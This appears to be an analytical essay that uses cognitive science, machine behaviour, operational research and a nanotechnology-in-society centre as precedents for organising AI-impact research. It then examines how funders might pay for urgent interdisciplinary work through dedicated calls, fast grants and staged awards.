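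The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977. Two of its four founders worked in AI, and the other two were psychologists with a strong interest in it. George Miller and his co-authors then wrote a report for the Sloan Foundation that defined the field by a common objective of discovering how the mind represents and computes things and how the brain makes this possible. Three of the journal's founders incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

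The University of California, San Diego, opened the first department of cognitive science in 1986, nine years after the first volume of the journal *Cognitive Science*. Few universities followed. Degree programmes spread more easily, because several departments could run one together. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, written in the late twentieth century, reports more than 40 undergraduate programmes, most of them interdepartmental.

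### Four measures of cognitive science

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) asked whether all this had produced the integrated science that the name implies. They used two indicators drawn from publication records and two that describe universities.

They began with the departments of researchers who published in *Cognitive Science*. According to figures that Coltheart quotes, more than half of the affiliations were to psychology, 8.5 per cent to computer science, 7 per cent to neuroscience, 3 per cent to philosophy and 1 per cent to anthropology. After 2000, fewer than 10 per cent were to departments or programmes of cognitive science.

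They then examined the journal's citation environment, the group of journals that it cites or that cite it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014. In all three years, psychology journals dominated and anthropology and philosophy journals were missing. The group shrank by 23 per cent over the period, and by 2014 it no longer included any computer science journals. An earlier bibliometric history, *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012), had also found that the journal was arguably becoming increasingly part of psychology.

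Núñez and colleagues checked whether the field trained its own teachers by looking at where the staff of its doctoral departments had studied. The field had never had more than a handful of these departments, and most of their staff still held doctorates in one of the founding disciplines, whereas lecturers in mathematics or linguistics normally have a doctorate in the subject they teach.

The last indicator was the undergraduate curriculum at 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science. Only eight (24 per cent) required students to take more than half of their courses in subjects labelled as cognitive science. Eighteen required a quarter or less, and seven required none. No discipline appeared in the core requirements of more than 80 per cent of the institutions, and anthropology appeared in none. Even if the survey missed some programmes, 33 is far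 fewer than the hundreds of American institutions that offer degrees in physics.

Goldrick (2025) reproduces these curriculum figures in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* and describes one programme without a department from the inside. Its students take 14 courses for the major, but only two of the required courses are specifically for them. The programme has the equivalent of half a teaching post to itself.

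Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They contrast it with biochemistry, which integrated its parent disciplines. They attribute the failure partly to intellectual problems. Early AI could not handle common sense or everyday language, which weakened the founding idea that thinking is computation, and researchers struggled to fit culture into the picture. The word "cognitive" also came to mean different things. In psychology it usually refers to one approach, which treats the mind as an information processor. In linguistics it names a school that opposes Noam Chomsky's theories, although those theories helped to inspire cognitive science.

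### Replies to the verdict

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published 11 commentaries on the article. In one, Gentner disputes the article's account of what the founders wanted. She asked two of them, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had intended a cohesive subject with integrated theories. Norman replied that he had definitely not expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and biology have no single coherent view of their subjects either. Collins said they had simply wanted a journal for theoretical exchange between AI, psychology and computational linguistics.

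Recollections after 40 years are weak evidence of intentions. The journal's subtitle is better evidence because it dates from the time. Coltheart points out that it has been "A Multidisciplinary Journal" from the beginning, which fits Collins's account.

Gentner also thinks a single theory would have done harm. In the 1980s some researchers began to model the mind with artificial neural networks instead of symbols and rules, and the two camps attacked each other fiercely in print. The journal and the conference accepted work from both. A field that had already settled on symbols might have shut the newcomers out. She compares cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages who are working on a common problem. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others.

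Gentner agrees entirely with the critics, though, that psychology dominates the field. In her own count of selected issues, psychologists were about a quarter of the journal's authors in 1978 and more than half in 2008. She also cites Richard Cooper's figures, which are based on the subjects that authors chose for their own submissions (they could choose several). The share that chose psychology fell slightly, from 78 per cent in 2002–2006 to 70.7 per cent in 2015–2019, while the share that chose AI or computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. Two AI researchers had helped to found the field, but it was losing its AI researchers, some of them to industrial projects that had nothing to do with human thought. Gentner suggests, among other things, that reviewers stop demanding new experiments on people in every paper, since a good computer simulation or analysis of texts should be publishable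 without one.

Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, examined the society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which began in 2009 and publishes collections of papers on chosen topics. Of its first 42 topics, 13 involved anthropology, and 12 per cent of the individual contributions dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. This is much higher than the 1 per cent of affiliations in the older journal, although the two figures measure different things. The journal's editors also set out to recruit work from outside the mainstream, so Bender's results show that editors can widen a journal's range but are a poor guide to who works in the field.

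She also offers the two fields' difference in size as a reason for the imbalance. The American Psychological Association had more than 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000. If members of both submitted papers at the same rate, psychologists would write 92 per cent of the two groups' submissions, even if the editors were unbiased. The expected imbalance is greater still because cognitive research is a much larger part of psychology than of anthropology.

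Other critics questioned the standard of success. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argue that the criteria do not reflect the true nature of the field, which they consider thriving in both research and education. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, doubts that even cognitive psychology has a settled enough curriculum to pass. He sees the differences between departments as sensible specialisation, because no department can be strong in six disciplines. If one concentrates on linguistics and another on neuroscience, a fall in neuroscience funding would not hurt every department.

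Schunn also objects to the method Núñez and colleagues used to group journals. Hierarchical cluster analysis always arranges its results as a tree, with each journal on one branch. A journal that connects several disciplines belongs on several branches, but the method can put it on only one. This limitation weakens their claim that psychology has absorbed the field's literature, but it doesn't affect their figures on courses or doctorates.

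Coltheart objects that an author's department is a poor guide to what is in a paper, so he read all 131 papers in the journal's 2021 volume. He judged that 77 of them (59 per cent) drew on at least two disciplines. Every paper drew on cognitive psychology, 38 on linguistics, 26 on AI and only six on anthropology. Coltheart accepts that others might arrive at slightly different numbers. His count suggests that people employed in psychology departments do use ideas from elsewhere, although about four in ten papers in this multidisciplinary journal used a single discipline.

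In *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin'* (2020), Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries by stressing the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. They wrote that cognitive science began as multidisciplinary and has remained so. They again cited the imbalance between disciplines and the lack of a conceptual core and a consistent curriculum.

Later studies have not settled whether psychology dominates cognitive science. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) compared journals from 2012 to 2022. Psychology departments employed 57 per cent of first authors in two cognitive science journals and 59 per cent in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, used software to compare the similarity of texts and found that cognitive science engaged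 with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science in a balanced way. Both results could be true, since researchers in psychology departments can write papers that draw heavily on other fields.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a field has failed if its disciplines exchange ideas without merging. The facts about institutions matter more to someone thinking of founding a discipline, and Gentner, Bender and Schunn dispute few of them. Forty years after the journal began, cognitive science had a society, two journals, a large conference and dozens of degrees, but most of its staff still came from older disciplines.

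Posts in cognitive science often belong to other disciplines as well. At the University of Arizona, eight tenure-track academics hold part of their appointments in cognitive science but have their main posts in departments such as psychology. Only one lecturer has a full appointment in cognitive science. The University of Vienna has a looser arrangement, according to its *Faculty Representatives* page. A research hub organised cognitive science there until March 2026, and since April each participating faculty has had a representative for the subject.

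Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, find the shortage of cognitive science departments unsurprising. Making every doctoral student an expert in all the field's disciplines would take too long, so universities train students thoroughly in one and give them a working knowledge of others. Rosenbloom and Forbus believe this works reasonably well and that young cognitive scientists are starting to share a technical language. If they are right, much of the benefit came from training that an existing department could provide.

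A discipline of AI-impact research would face the same problem of unequal numbers between fields as cognitive science. If computer scientists or economists greatly outnumbered sociologists and education researchers, they would probably write and review most of the papers. The founders could reserve seats on editorial boards and recruit papers from smaller disciplines, as the editors of *Topics in Cognitive Science* did, but they would have to keep doing so.

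### Machine behaviour

Twenty-three researchers from computer science, economics, biology, psychology and other disciplines published *Machine behaviour* in *Nature* in April 2019. The lead author was Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rahwan and his colleagues noted that the people who studied how AI systems behave were mostly the people who built them, and that few of these people were trained to study behaviour. They proposed an interdisciplinary field that would observe machines in the settings where they operate, much as biologists observe animals.

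Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. For software that sorts job applications, the questions become which details of a CV raise an applicant's score, what data the developer trained it on, why employers keep using it, and which features it inherited from earlier products. They also wanted researchers to study groups of machines, and machines and people together. They warned of legal obstacles, since a company's terms of service may forbid the automated tests outside researchers need to run. Their article was a research agenda and contained much more about questions and methods than about departments or degrees.

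Here too, useful results came before the field had a name. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. They needed no new discipline for this work, although they had to assemble a new set of photographs with a better balance of skin types.

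The clearest institutional result is the Center for Humans and Machines, which Rahwan founded in 2019 at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The subject had research posts there within months of the article because the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, appoints directors and lets them build their own groups. Members of the centre have produced the kind of study the article called for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated more when a machine reported for them, and most when they could give it a vague goal instead of explicit instructions to lie.

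Machine behaviour doesn't appear to have a university department, a doctorate or a major journal under its own name. Seven and a half years is too short a time to call this a failure, since cognitive science took nine years to get from a journal to its first department. The article has been cited hundreds of times, but a citation can be a passing mention, so the count is weak evidence of whether anyone regards machine behaviour as their field.

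Much of the research the article described now goes on under other names. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a language model tests psychologists had designed for people. The model did well on many of them but poorly on causal reasoning. Thilo Hagendorff has called such work "machine psychology". METR and other evaluators test what AI agents can do and how they do it, usually without reference to ethology. The subject has grown a great deal since 2019, but most of that growth is probably due more to the spread of language models than to the call for a new field.

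### Operational research

Operational research uses scientific methods to improve decisions about how to run an operation, such as defending a city or scheduling a factory's work. The term dates from about 1938, when British scientists who had developed radar began to study how the air force could best use it. In 1940 General Frederick Pile, the head of Britain's anti-aircraft guns, took on the physicist Patrick Blackett as his scientific adviser. Pile's gunners had new radar sets but couldn't aim well with them.

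Blackett's first group had 11 members: three physiologists, two mathematicians, two mathematical physicists, an astrophysicist, another physicist, a surveyor and an army officer. *Studies of War* (1962), a collection of Blackett's papers, describes how they began by working out how to plot radar readings with pencil and paper and predict an aircraft's position from the plot. The machines that calculated where to aim had been designed for gunners who could see the target, and radar readings were too rough for the machines to use.

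At the start of the Blitz in September 1940, anti-aircraft guns fired about 20,000 shells for every aircraft they shot down. By the following summer the figure was about 4,000. Better radar sets and more practised crews helped, but so did the scientists, who had given the gunners usable advice within months.

The scientists also learned to distrust their data. Batteries on the coast seemed to need only half as many shells to shoot down an aircraft as batteries inland, because gunners everywhere overestimated their successes and officers could correct the claims only inland, where they could count the wrecks. The scientists had first looked for an explanation in the radar or the terrain.

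In 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted submarines. There the physicist E. J. Williams noticed that crews set their depth charges to explode at about 100 feet, assuming a submarine would have dived by the time they attacked. But crews lost track of submarines that had dived that far, and could aim accurately only at those on or near the surface, where a charge exploding at 100 feet did little damage. Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet, and attacks became several times more likely to sink a submarine.

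Blackett's later group at the Admiralty studied the size of convoys. Evenly spaced merchant ships occupy an area proportional to their number, N, but the perimeter that the escorts must guard grows only with √N, so doubling the number of ships lengthens it by about 41 per cent. Records of past convoys also supported the case for larger ones, because the extra ships had not added to the losses. Convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 per cent of them, or about 0.8 ships per convoy, and those averaging 54 had lost 1.1 per cent, or about 0.6 ships per convoy.

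These teams had advantages that a study of AI and employment would lack. They worked beside the commanders who would use their advice and could see military records closed to outsiders. They didn't have to publish, and the war had suspended the ordinary competition for academic jobs. Their questions also had countable answers, such as the number of submarines sunk or ships lost. A team that used employers' payroll data to count junior hires would be in a similar position, but a team that studied what trainees no longer learn would not.

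After the war, many of the scientists went back to their universities, as Blackett did to physics in Manchester. Others took the methods into the coal and steel industries, and the armed forces kept their own research sections. Veterans of the work founded an Operational Research Club in London in 1948, which became the Operational Research Society in 1953. The field's first journal, *Operational Research Quarterly*, appeared in 1950, and Americans founded their own society in 1952. John Little, who finished at MIT in 1955, generally counts as the first person to earn a doctorate in the subject. Lancaster University appointed Britain's first professor of operational research in 1964.

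Operational research did become a discipline, and its first doctorate came 15 years after Blackett's first team, about as long as bioethics took to reach most medical schools. The wartime work on aiming guns had not required a discipline. According to Russell Ackoff, one of the field's American pioneers, the discipline also lost some of what had made the teams useful. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), he complained that university departments had replaced mixed teams with a set of mathematical techniques. He said graduates looked for problems that suited the techniques, and managers stopped consulting them about the most important decisions. Ackoff was a disappointed insider writing a polemic, and airlines and logistics companies still use the techniques widely. Still, his complaint suggests that a discipline may not preserve the mix of people who created it.

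### The Center for Nanotechnology in Society

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, and asked for research on its effects on society. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, responded with a grant competition for centres on the subject. In 2005 it chose Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to host the two largest. The Arizona centre, led by the political scientist David Guston, received $6.2 million for five years. NSF renewed the grant in 2010 with about $6.5 million for another five years, and the centre's work under that grant ended in 2016.

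The centre's subject resembled AI-impact research in that most of the effects had yet to happen. Guston and his colleagues therefore tried to influence the technology while scientists were still developing it. Their approach, which they called "anticipatory governance", combined foresight about plausible uses, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists worked alongside scientists and engineers.

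One of the centre's early results came about two years after it opened, from a survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology researchers. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues found that the researchers were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems. This was unusual, since scientists tend to be less worried than the public about a new technology. Regulators could use the finding while few products were on sale.

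In 2008 the centre organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which 74 members of the public at six sites spent a month discussing the use of nanotechnology and other methods to enhance human abilities. A related project, directed by Erik Fisher and funded by a separate NSF grant, placed ten doctoral students from the humanities and social sciences in laboratories. Each student compared two laboratories and talked regularly with the researchers about the choices they were making. Partners at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a database of nanotechnology publications and patents, so they had to decide which papers counted as nanotechnology.

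The centre's influence is harder to establish than its output. A survey or a citizens' forum can inform a regulator without leaving any trace in a regulation, and a scientist who alters an experiment after talking to a sociologist might have altered it anyway.

Most of what survived the centre dealt with new technologies in general. Guston became the first editor of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which began in 2014, and the founding director of Arizona State's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, which opened in 2015. The school has permanent staff and awards degrees, including doctorates. The centre had a fixed term, but its people and methods gained a permanent place because the university was willing to pay for one, and because its people had broadened the subject before the nanotechnology money ran out.

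### The four cases compared

| | Cognitive science | Machine behaviour | Operational research | Center for Nanotechnology in Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | AI researchers and psychologists, with a journal in 1977 | 23 researchers from several disciplines, with an article in 2019 | British armed forces and scientists, with Blackett's team in 1940 | NSF and Arizona State University, with a grant in 2005 |
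| Aim | To explain how the mind works | To study AI systems as biologists study animals | To make better use of weapons and equipment | To anticipate the effects of nanotechnology and influence its development |
| First useful results | 1950s, before the field had a name | By 2018, before the article | Within a year | About two years |
| Own posts | First department in 1986, after nine years | Research centre in 2019, but apparently no department | Wartime posts at once; first British professor in 1964 | Fixed-term posts at once; a permanent school from 2015 |
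| Own doctorates | From a handful of departments | Apparently none under that name | 1955, after 15 years | In the permanent school, on innovation in general |
| What remains | A society, two journals and many degrees, with mostly borrowed staff | A research centre and a literature under several names | A discipline with societies, journals and degrees | A school and a journal, with a broader subject |

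People from existing disciplines had produced useful work in both new fields before anyone declared them. A call for a new field may have helped later researchers find one another, but the early results didn't depend on it. The two programmes were quick, but the nanotechnology centre's two years would be too long for a question about AI that needs an answer by December 2027.

The programmes also had lasting effects, despite their fixed terms. Operational research became a discipline, while cognitive science, which began with its own journal and society, still depends on other departments for most of its staff. This suggests that a university that eventually wants a new discipline doesn't have to found it first. A successful team can create demand for posts and degrees, and by then its members know which methods are worth teaching.

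### What so few cases can show

These four cases show that a mixed team can give usable advice within a year and that a field can keep its journals and degrees for decades with few staff of its own, but they cannot show how often either happens. If only 22 per cent of problem-focused programmes succeeded, two chosen at random would both be successes about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Even two successes out of two are therefore compatible with a low success rate, and these two programmes are far from a random sample.

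Some of the difference in speed between the columns of the table must also come from the questions the groups worked on, not only from how they were organised. Blackett's teams had to improve the aim of existing guns, and founding a discipline to do that would have been absurd. Cognitive scientists wanted to explain the mind, which no team could have done in two years.

Lists of precedents are also biased because failures tend to disappear from the record. Suppose that funders start 100 mixed teams and ten succeed. If historians write about nine of the ten successes but only one in 20 of the failures, their books will describe nine successes and four or five failures. A reader would infer a success rate of about two in three, when the true rate was one in ten.

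The published record may overstate the success of temporary teams more than that of new disciplines, because failed teams probably leave less evidence than failed fields. A proposal for a field leaves at least an article, and people still discuss machine behaviour partly because the proposal appeared in *Nature*. Cognitive science had enough members left to argue in public about whether it had failed. A team that breaks up after a year of quarrels over method may leave only a final report to its funder, and in wartime even that could be secret. Much of the early history of operational research comes from participants, who had reason to remember the advice that worked.

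A funder can avoid much of this bias by choosing cases without regard to how they turned out. It could list every award from one past competition and find out what each produced. It could start with NSF's 2005 competition, including the Santa Barbara centre and the smaller awards as well as Arizona's. The figures on Duke University's interdisciplinary initiatives are closer to this method because they include the initiatives that closed.

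## Paying for the work: open competitions and dedicated calls

The Arizona nanotechnology centre won its money in an NSF competition reserved for its subject. Most researchers apply to open competitions, in which proposals on every subject compete for the same budget. A mixed team studying entry-level jobs could enter one, but the reviewers might know only economics or only computer science.

### Success rates in an open competition

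*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) measured how proposals that span several fields fare, using all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. These included rejected proposals, which most earlier analyses lacked. The programme funds fundamental research in every academic subject. In its one national round each year, it received about 3,500 proposals and funded 15 to 20 per cent of them.

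Applicants had to choose one or more of 1,238 research fields from an official list and give each choice a percentage weight. The list is a hierarchy in which narrow fields belong to groups such as evolutionary biology, and groups belong to divisions such as the biological sciences. Bromham and colleagues treated this hierarchy like an evolutionary tree and scored each proposal with a measure that ecologists use to compare the diversity of species in different places. The score, called interdisciplinary distance, runs from 0 for a single field to 1 for evenly weighted fields that are as far apart as possible.

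For a proposal with two fields, the measure reduces to

distance = 4p(1 − p)d

where p is the weight of one field and d is the separation of the two fields in the hierarchy, from 0 to 1. Suppose that economics and computing have the maximum separation, so d = 1. A proposal that weights them equally scores 1, one with an 80:20 split scores 0.64, and one with a 90:10 split scores 0.36. An economist who adds a little computer science to a project therefore gets a much lower score than a team that depends equally on both.

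Bromham and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results:

probability of funding = logit⁻¹(−1.355 − 0.403 × distance)

The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 20.5 per cent at distance 0 and 14.7 per cent at distance 1. If attempts were independent, an applicant would need 1/p attempts on average to win a grant, where p is now the probability of funding.

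| Interdisciplinary distance | Success per application | Average applications per grant | Chance of a grant within two rounds | Chance within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 4.9 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17.4% | 5.7 | 32% | 44% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 6.8 | 27% | 38% |

Because the rounds are yearly, the most interdisciplinary teams would wait almost two years longer on average, winning nearly six years after their first application instead of nearly four. Real attempts are not independent, since applicants revise their proposals after reading the reviews, weak proposals fail repeatedly, and many people give up. The table is therefore a better guide to the size of the gap than to how long any one team would wait.

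For an urgent question, the low success rate of even single-field proposals matters more than the gap between them and mixed-field ones. About four in five single-field proposals fail in each yearly round, and a team that has to report by December 2027 can enter only one round, or perhaps two. A yearly open competition would therefore be a poor way to pay for research with a deadline, even if a funder removed the whole disadvantage that mixed-field proposals face.

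The disadvantage persisted when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main research field, the number of fields and investigators, and the type of university. Team size doesn't explain it, because proposals with more investigators did slightly better. Averaging between strong and weak fields doesn't explain it either. If it did, applicants from less successful fields would have gained by adding a more successful one, but success rates fell in nearly every field as proposals combined more distant fields. These results come from one country's scheme for fundamental research, however, and the applicants chose their own field codes.

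### Why the success rate falls

Reviewers may be a poor match for these proposals, or the proposals may be weaker. Bromham and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, draws on her own research, on whether doctors should prescribe heroin to dependent users, to illustrate the trouble with reviewers. The police feared a "honeypot effect", in which the treatment would attract users from elsewhere, but none of the disciplines involved had thought of it. An estimate of the number of heroin users was essential to the project but routine work for a demographer. Only the economists did work that was new to their own discipline. A reviewer from a single discipline could have thought some of the project irrelevant and the rest dull. A labour economist might react the same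 way to a plan for counting trainees in 40 law firms, even if a ministry badly needed the count.

Bammer accepts that the proposals may also have been worse. Members of a mixed team must spend time learning one another's methods and agreeing on terms, which can leave less time to improve the plan. Better reviewers would correct an unfair judgement, but if the proposals are weak, reserving money for them would fund weaker research unless the funder also helped teams to prepare.

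A European scheme provides some evidence that how proposals are reviewed matters. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals to European Cooperation in Science and Technology (COST), with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. They found that a proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity barely affected its score. COST has no disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise (Seeber, 2022, *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*).

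Interdisciplinary proposals did not score lower at COST, which suggests that they are not always weaker and do not always look too risky. But COST funds networks that connect researchers in different countries, and breadth may be an advantage in a network. Nobody sent the same proposals through both systems, so differences between the Australian and European schemes could also explain the contrast.

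Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, looked for the mechanism by observing grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewing panel members. She found that individual assessments were partial and tended towards "cognitive particularism", a preference for research that resembles the reviewer's own. Panel discussions, and the way funders organised the panels, could reinforce this tendency. Her exploratory study makes the explanation based on reviewers more plausible but cannot show how many grants applicants lose because of the bias.

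### Researchers with money from several councils

Interdisciplinary researchers can nevertheless do well over a career. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) analysed 44,419 grants that the UK's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a group of disciplines. Sun and colleagues counted researchers as interdisciplinary if they had won funding from at least two councils, and compared them with those funded by only one.

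They matched 709 pairs of lead researchers on their records from 2006 to 2010, including university, number and size of grants, publications and citations. From 2011 to 2018, the researchers funded by several councils won an average of 0.23 more grants than the specialists, or about one extra grant for every four people. Their grants also ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in value among awards from the same council and year. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, their papers received fewer citations within five years than the specialists' papers.

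These results are compatible with the Australian ones, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. A researcher who submits ten proposals, each with a 14.7 per cent chance of success, can expect 1.47 grants, while one who submits six with a 20.5 per cent chance can expect 1.23. That difference of 0.24 grants is close to the one Sun and colleagues found. They think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers become better at attracting money, but they cannot rule out that these researchers apply more often.

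Their measure also classifies people rather than projects. A chemist with one grant for chemistry and another for biology counts as interdisciplinary even if neither project combined the two. Anyone funded by two councils has already shown some skill at winning grants, and the comparison leaves out people who quit research before leading a project. The findings are encouraging for a researcher planning the next decade but don't help a new team that needs money this year.

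### Reserving the money and choosing the reviewers

A dedicated call is reserved for one question, so a proposal on entry-level jobs doesn't have to compete with one on monetary policy or computer vision. The funder can also open the call at any time, instead of waiting for a yearly round, and set a deadline for the answer.

A dedicated call still needs suitable reviewers. Laudel, in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel*, points out that interdisciplinary proposals have no peers in the usual sense of people who work in the same field on similar topics. She argues that a suitable form of panel review can counteract this problem. A dedicated programme gave British researchers who apply physics to biology a review panel with members from both disciplines. *The Physics of Life* (2023) describes the panel as an important success and suggests making such panels routine.

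For research on entry-level jobs, the panel could include a labour economist, a computer scientist who tests AI agents, a sociologist of work, and someone from the ministry that will use the answer. Bammer, in *Funding*, also recommends including people who have done interdisciplinary research. They are more likely to understand why a team wants to pursue a question that belongs to none of its disciplines.

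Explicit criteria may also help. In *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues had a Dutch panel reassess four proposals using criteria written for interdisciplinary work. The criteria improved the discussion, but indicators based on publications and citations helped little. Four proposals are too few to show whether the panel would have chosen better research.

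The voting rule also affects which proposals are funded. Suppose that three reviewers judge each proposal independently, and that each supports a sound proposal with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.2. If the funder requires all three votes, it accepts 22 per cent of the sound proposals and fewer than 1 per cent of the weak ones. If it requires two, it accepts 65 per cent of the sound proposals and 10 per cent of the weak ones. If it requires only one, the figures rise to 94 and 49 per cent. Requiring consensus therefore especially disadvantages mixed proposals, because at least one reviewer is likely to be judging an unfamiliar method. Requiring two votes out of three would be a reasonable compromise for a funder that can tolerate some failures.

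UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the seven research councils, published a review of such choices in 2023. Its main recommendation was that funders design the application and review process separately for each funding opportunity. According to the review, there had been very little research on some arrangements, including panels that moderate scores as a group.

### Fast decisions

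A dedicated call can still take too long. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells applicants to expect a decision after 200 to 600 days. At that pace, a team that applied in early December 2026 would get a decision between June 2027 and July 2028, possibly after the EU's rules on AI in hiring start to apply on 2 December 2027.

Fast Grants, a privately financed programme for COVID-19 research, showed in 2020 how quickly a funder can award grants. Its founders, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, describe it in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z. They launched the programme about ten days after having the idea. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, and the first successful applicants heard within 48 hours. Decisions in later rounds took up to two weeks. Over the year the programme raised more than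 $50 million and made over 260 grants, averaging somewhat under $200,000 each. Recipients had to publish open-access preprints and send a one-paragraph monthly update.

The programme funded about 4 per cent of the more than 6,000 applications it received, a far smaller share than the Australian scheme funded. But applicants got a quick answer, and those who were rejected had spent only half an hour applying.

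Twenty reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, which works out to only four to eight minutes per application. Collison and his co-founders accepted some unfairness in exchange for speed, and looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. Only lead scientists already working on COVID-19 could apply, so reviewers could rely partly on a scientist's record in a familiar subject. A joint application from an economist and a computer scientist who had never worked together would be much harder to judge that quickly.

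In a survey of recipients, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said the grant sped up their work by a few months. Gratitude may have influenced these answers, and the founders think most recipients might have found money eventually. They estimate that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months, which would be a large gain for a question with a deadline a year away.

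UKRI funded urgent research on a larger scale during the pandemic. Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation of UKRI’s R&I funding response to COVID-19*, examined 1,194 awards worth £501 million, most of them meant to last 12 to 18 months. Of the award holders they surveyed, 70 per cent said they had achieved results faster than under earlier grants. Among those who had planned a product, process or solution, almost 40 per cent had one within six months. But about a quarter of respondents said that delays before the funding decision, and between the decision and the start of the project, were major obstacles, although UKRI was working much faster than usual.

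Earlier research and existing relationships also contributed to this speed. Almost all the awards in the evaluation's case studies built on earlier UKRI investments, and many researchers already knew both their collaborators and the officials who would use the results. A funder of AI-impact research can build some of these relationships by introducing economists, computer scientists and officials to one another before it opens a call. It can also arrange access to employers' payroll records in advance, since slow approvals and restricted data delayed many of the pandemic projects.

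UKRI also let the holders of 376 existing awards, worth more than £147 million, redirect their projects towards COVID-19, an approach that needs no new team. A research council could similarly let labour economists with a year left on their grants switch to studying the effects of AI. They would already have staff and perhaps data, and a small supplement could pay for a computer scientist to join them.

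### Paying in stages

Staged grants let a funder decide quickly without committing the whole budget to teams it barely knows. A funder with £2 million could give four teams £500,000 each at the start, or give ten teams £50,000 each for six months and then £500,000 to each of the best three. If one team in five could answer the question and the funder couldn't tell which beforehand, the first plan would include at least one capable team 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The second would do so 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), although the funder would still have to recognise a capable team from six months' work.

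The second funding decision must also be quick, or good researchers will take other jobs while they wait. Fast Grants often checked earlier results before making later awards and still decided within two weeks. For a study of junior hiring, the first stage might end with a working link to payroll data and one round of tests on AI agents. Reviewers can judge both more easily than a promise to integrate the disciplines later.

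Some holders of UKRI's pandemic awards said they would have achieved more with longer grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in a nationally representative survey how hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure. Longer and larger grants also made respondents less concerned with speed. Although the grants were hypothetical, the answers suggest that short awards suit questions with close deadlines, and that longer ones encourage risky work mainly among people whose jobs are already secure.

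A funder that is allowed to make small awards may still make few of them. NSF staff can give small grants to untested ideas, and a former director, Arden Bement, hoped these would reach 5 per cent of the budget. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter on science funding, they have stayed far below that level and their number has declined. A funder that wants a fast route for urgent research would do better to set aside a sum for it each year.

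### Whether dedicated money changes the research

Researchers can describe their existing work in the language of a new call, so reserving money for a topic doesn't guarantee new research. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, used matching to compare British scientists whose grants had a theme set by the funder with those who chose their own topics, 10,475 recipients in all. Recipients of thematic grants changed their topics more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended. Thematic grants also did not make recipients' research more diverse.

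This is a problem for a funder that hopes to found a discipline, because its recruits may leave when the grants stop. It is much less of a problem for a time-limited programme, whose members are meant to return to their earlier work.

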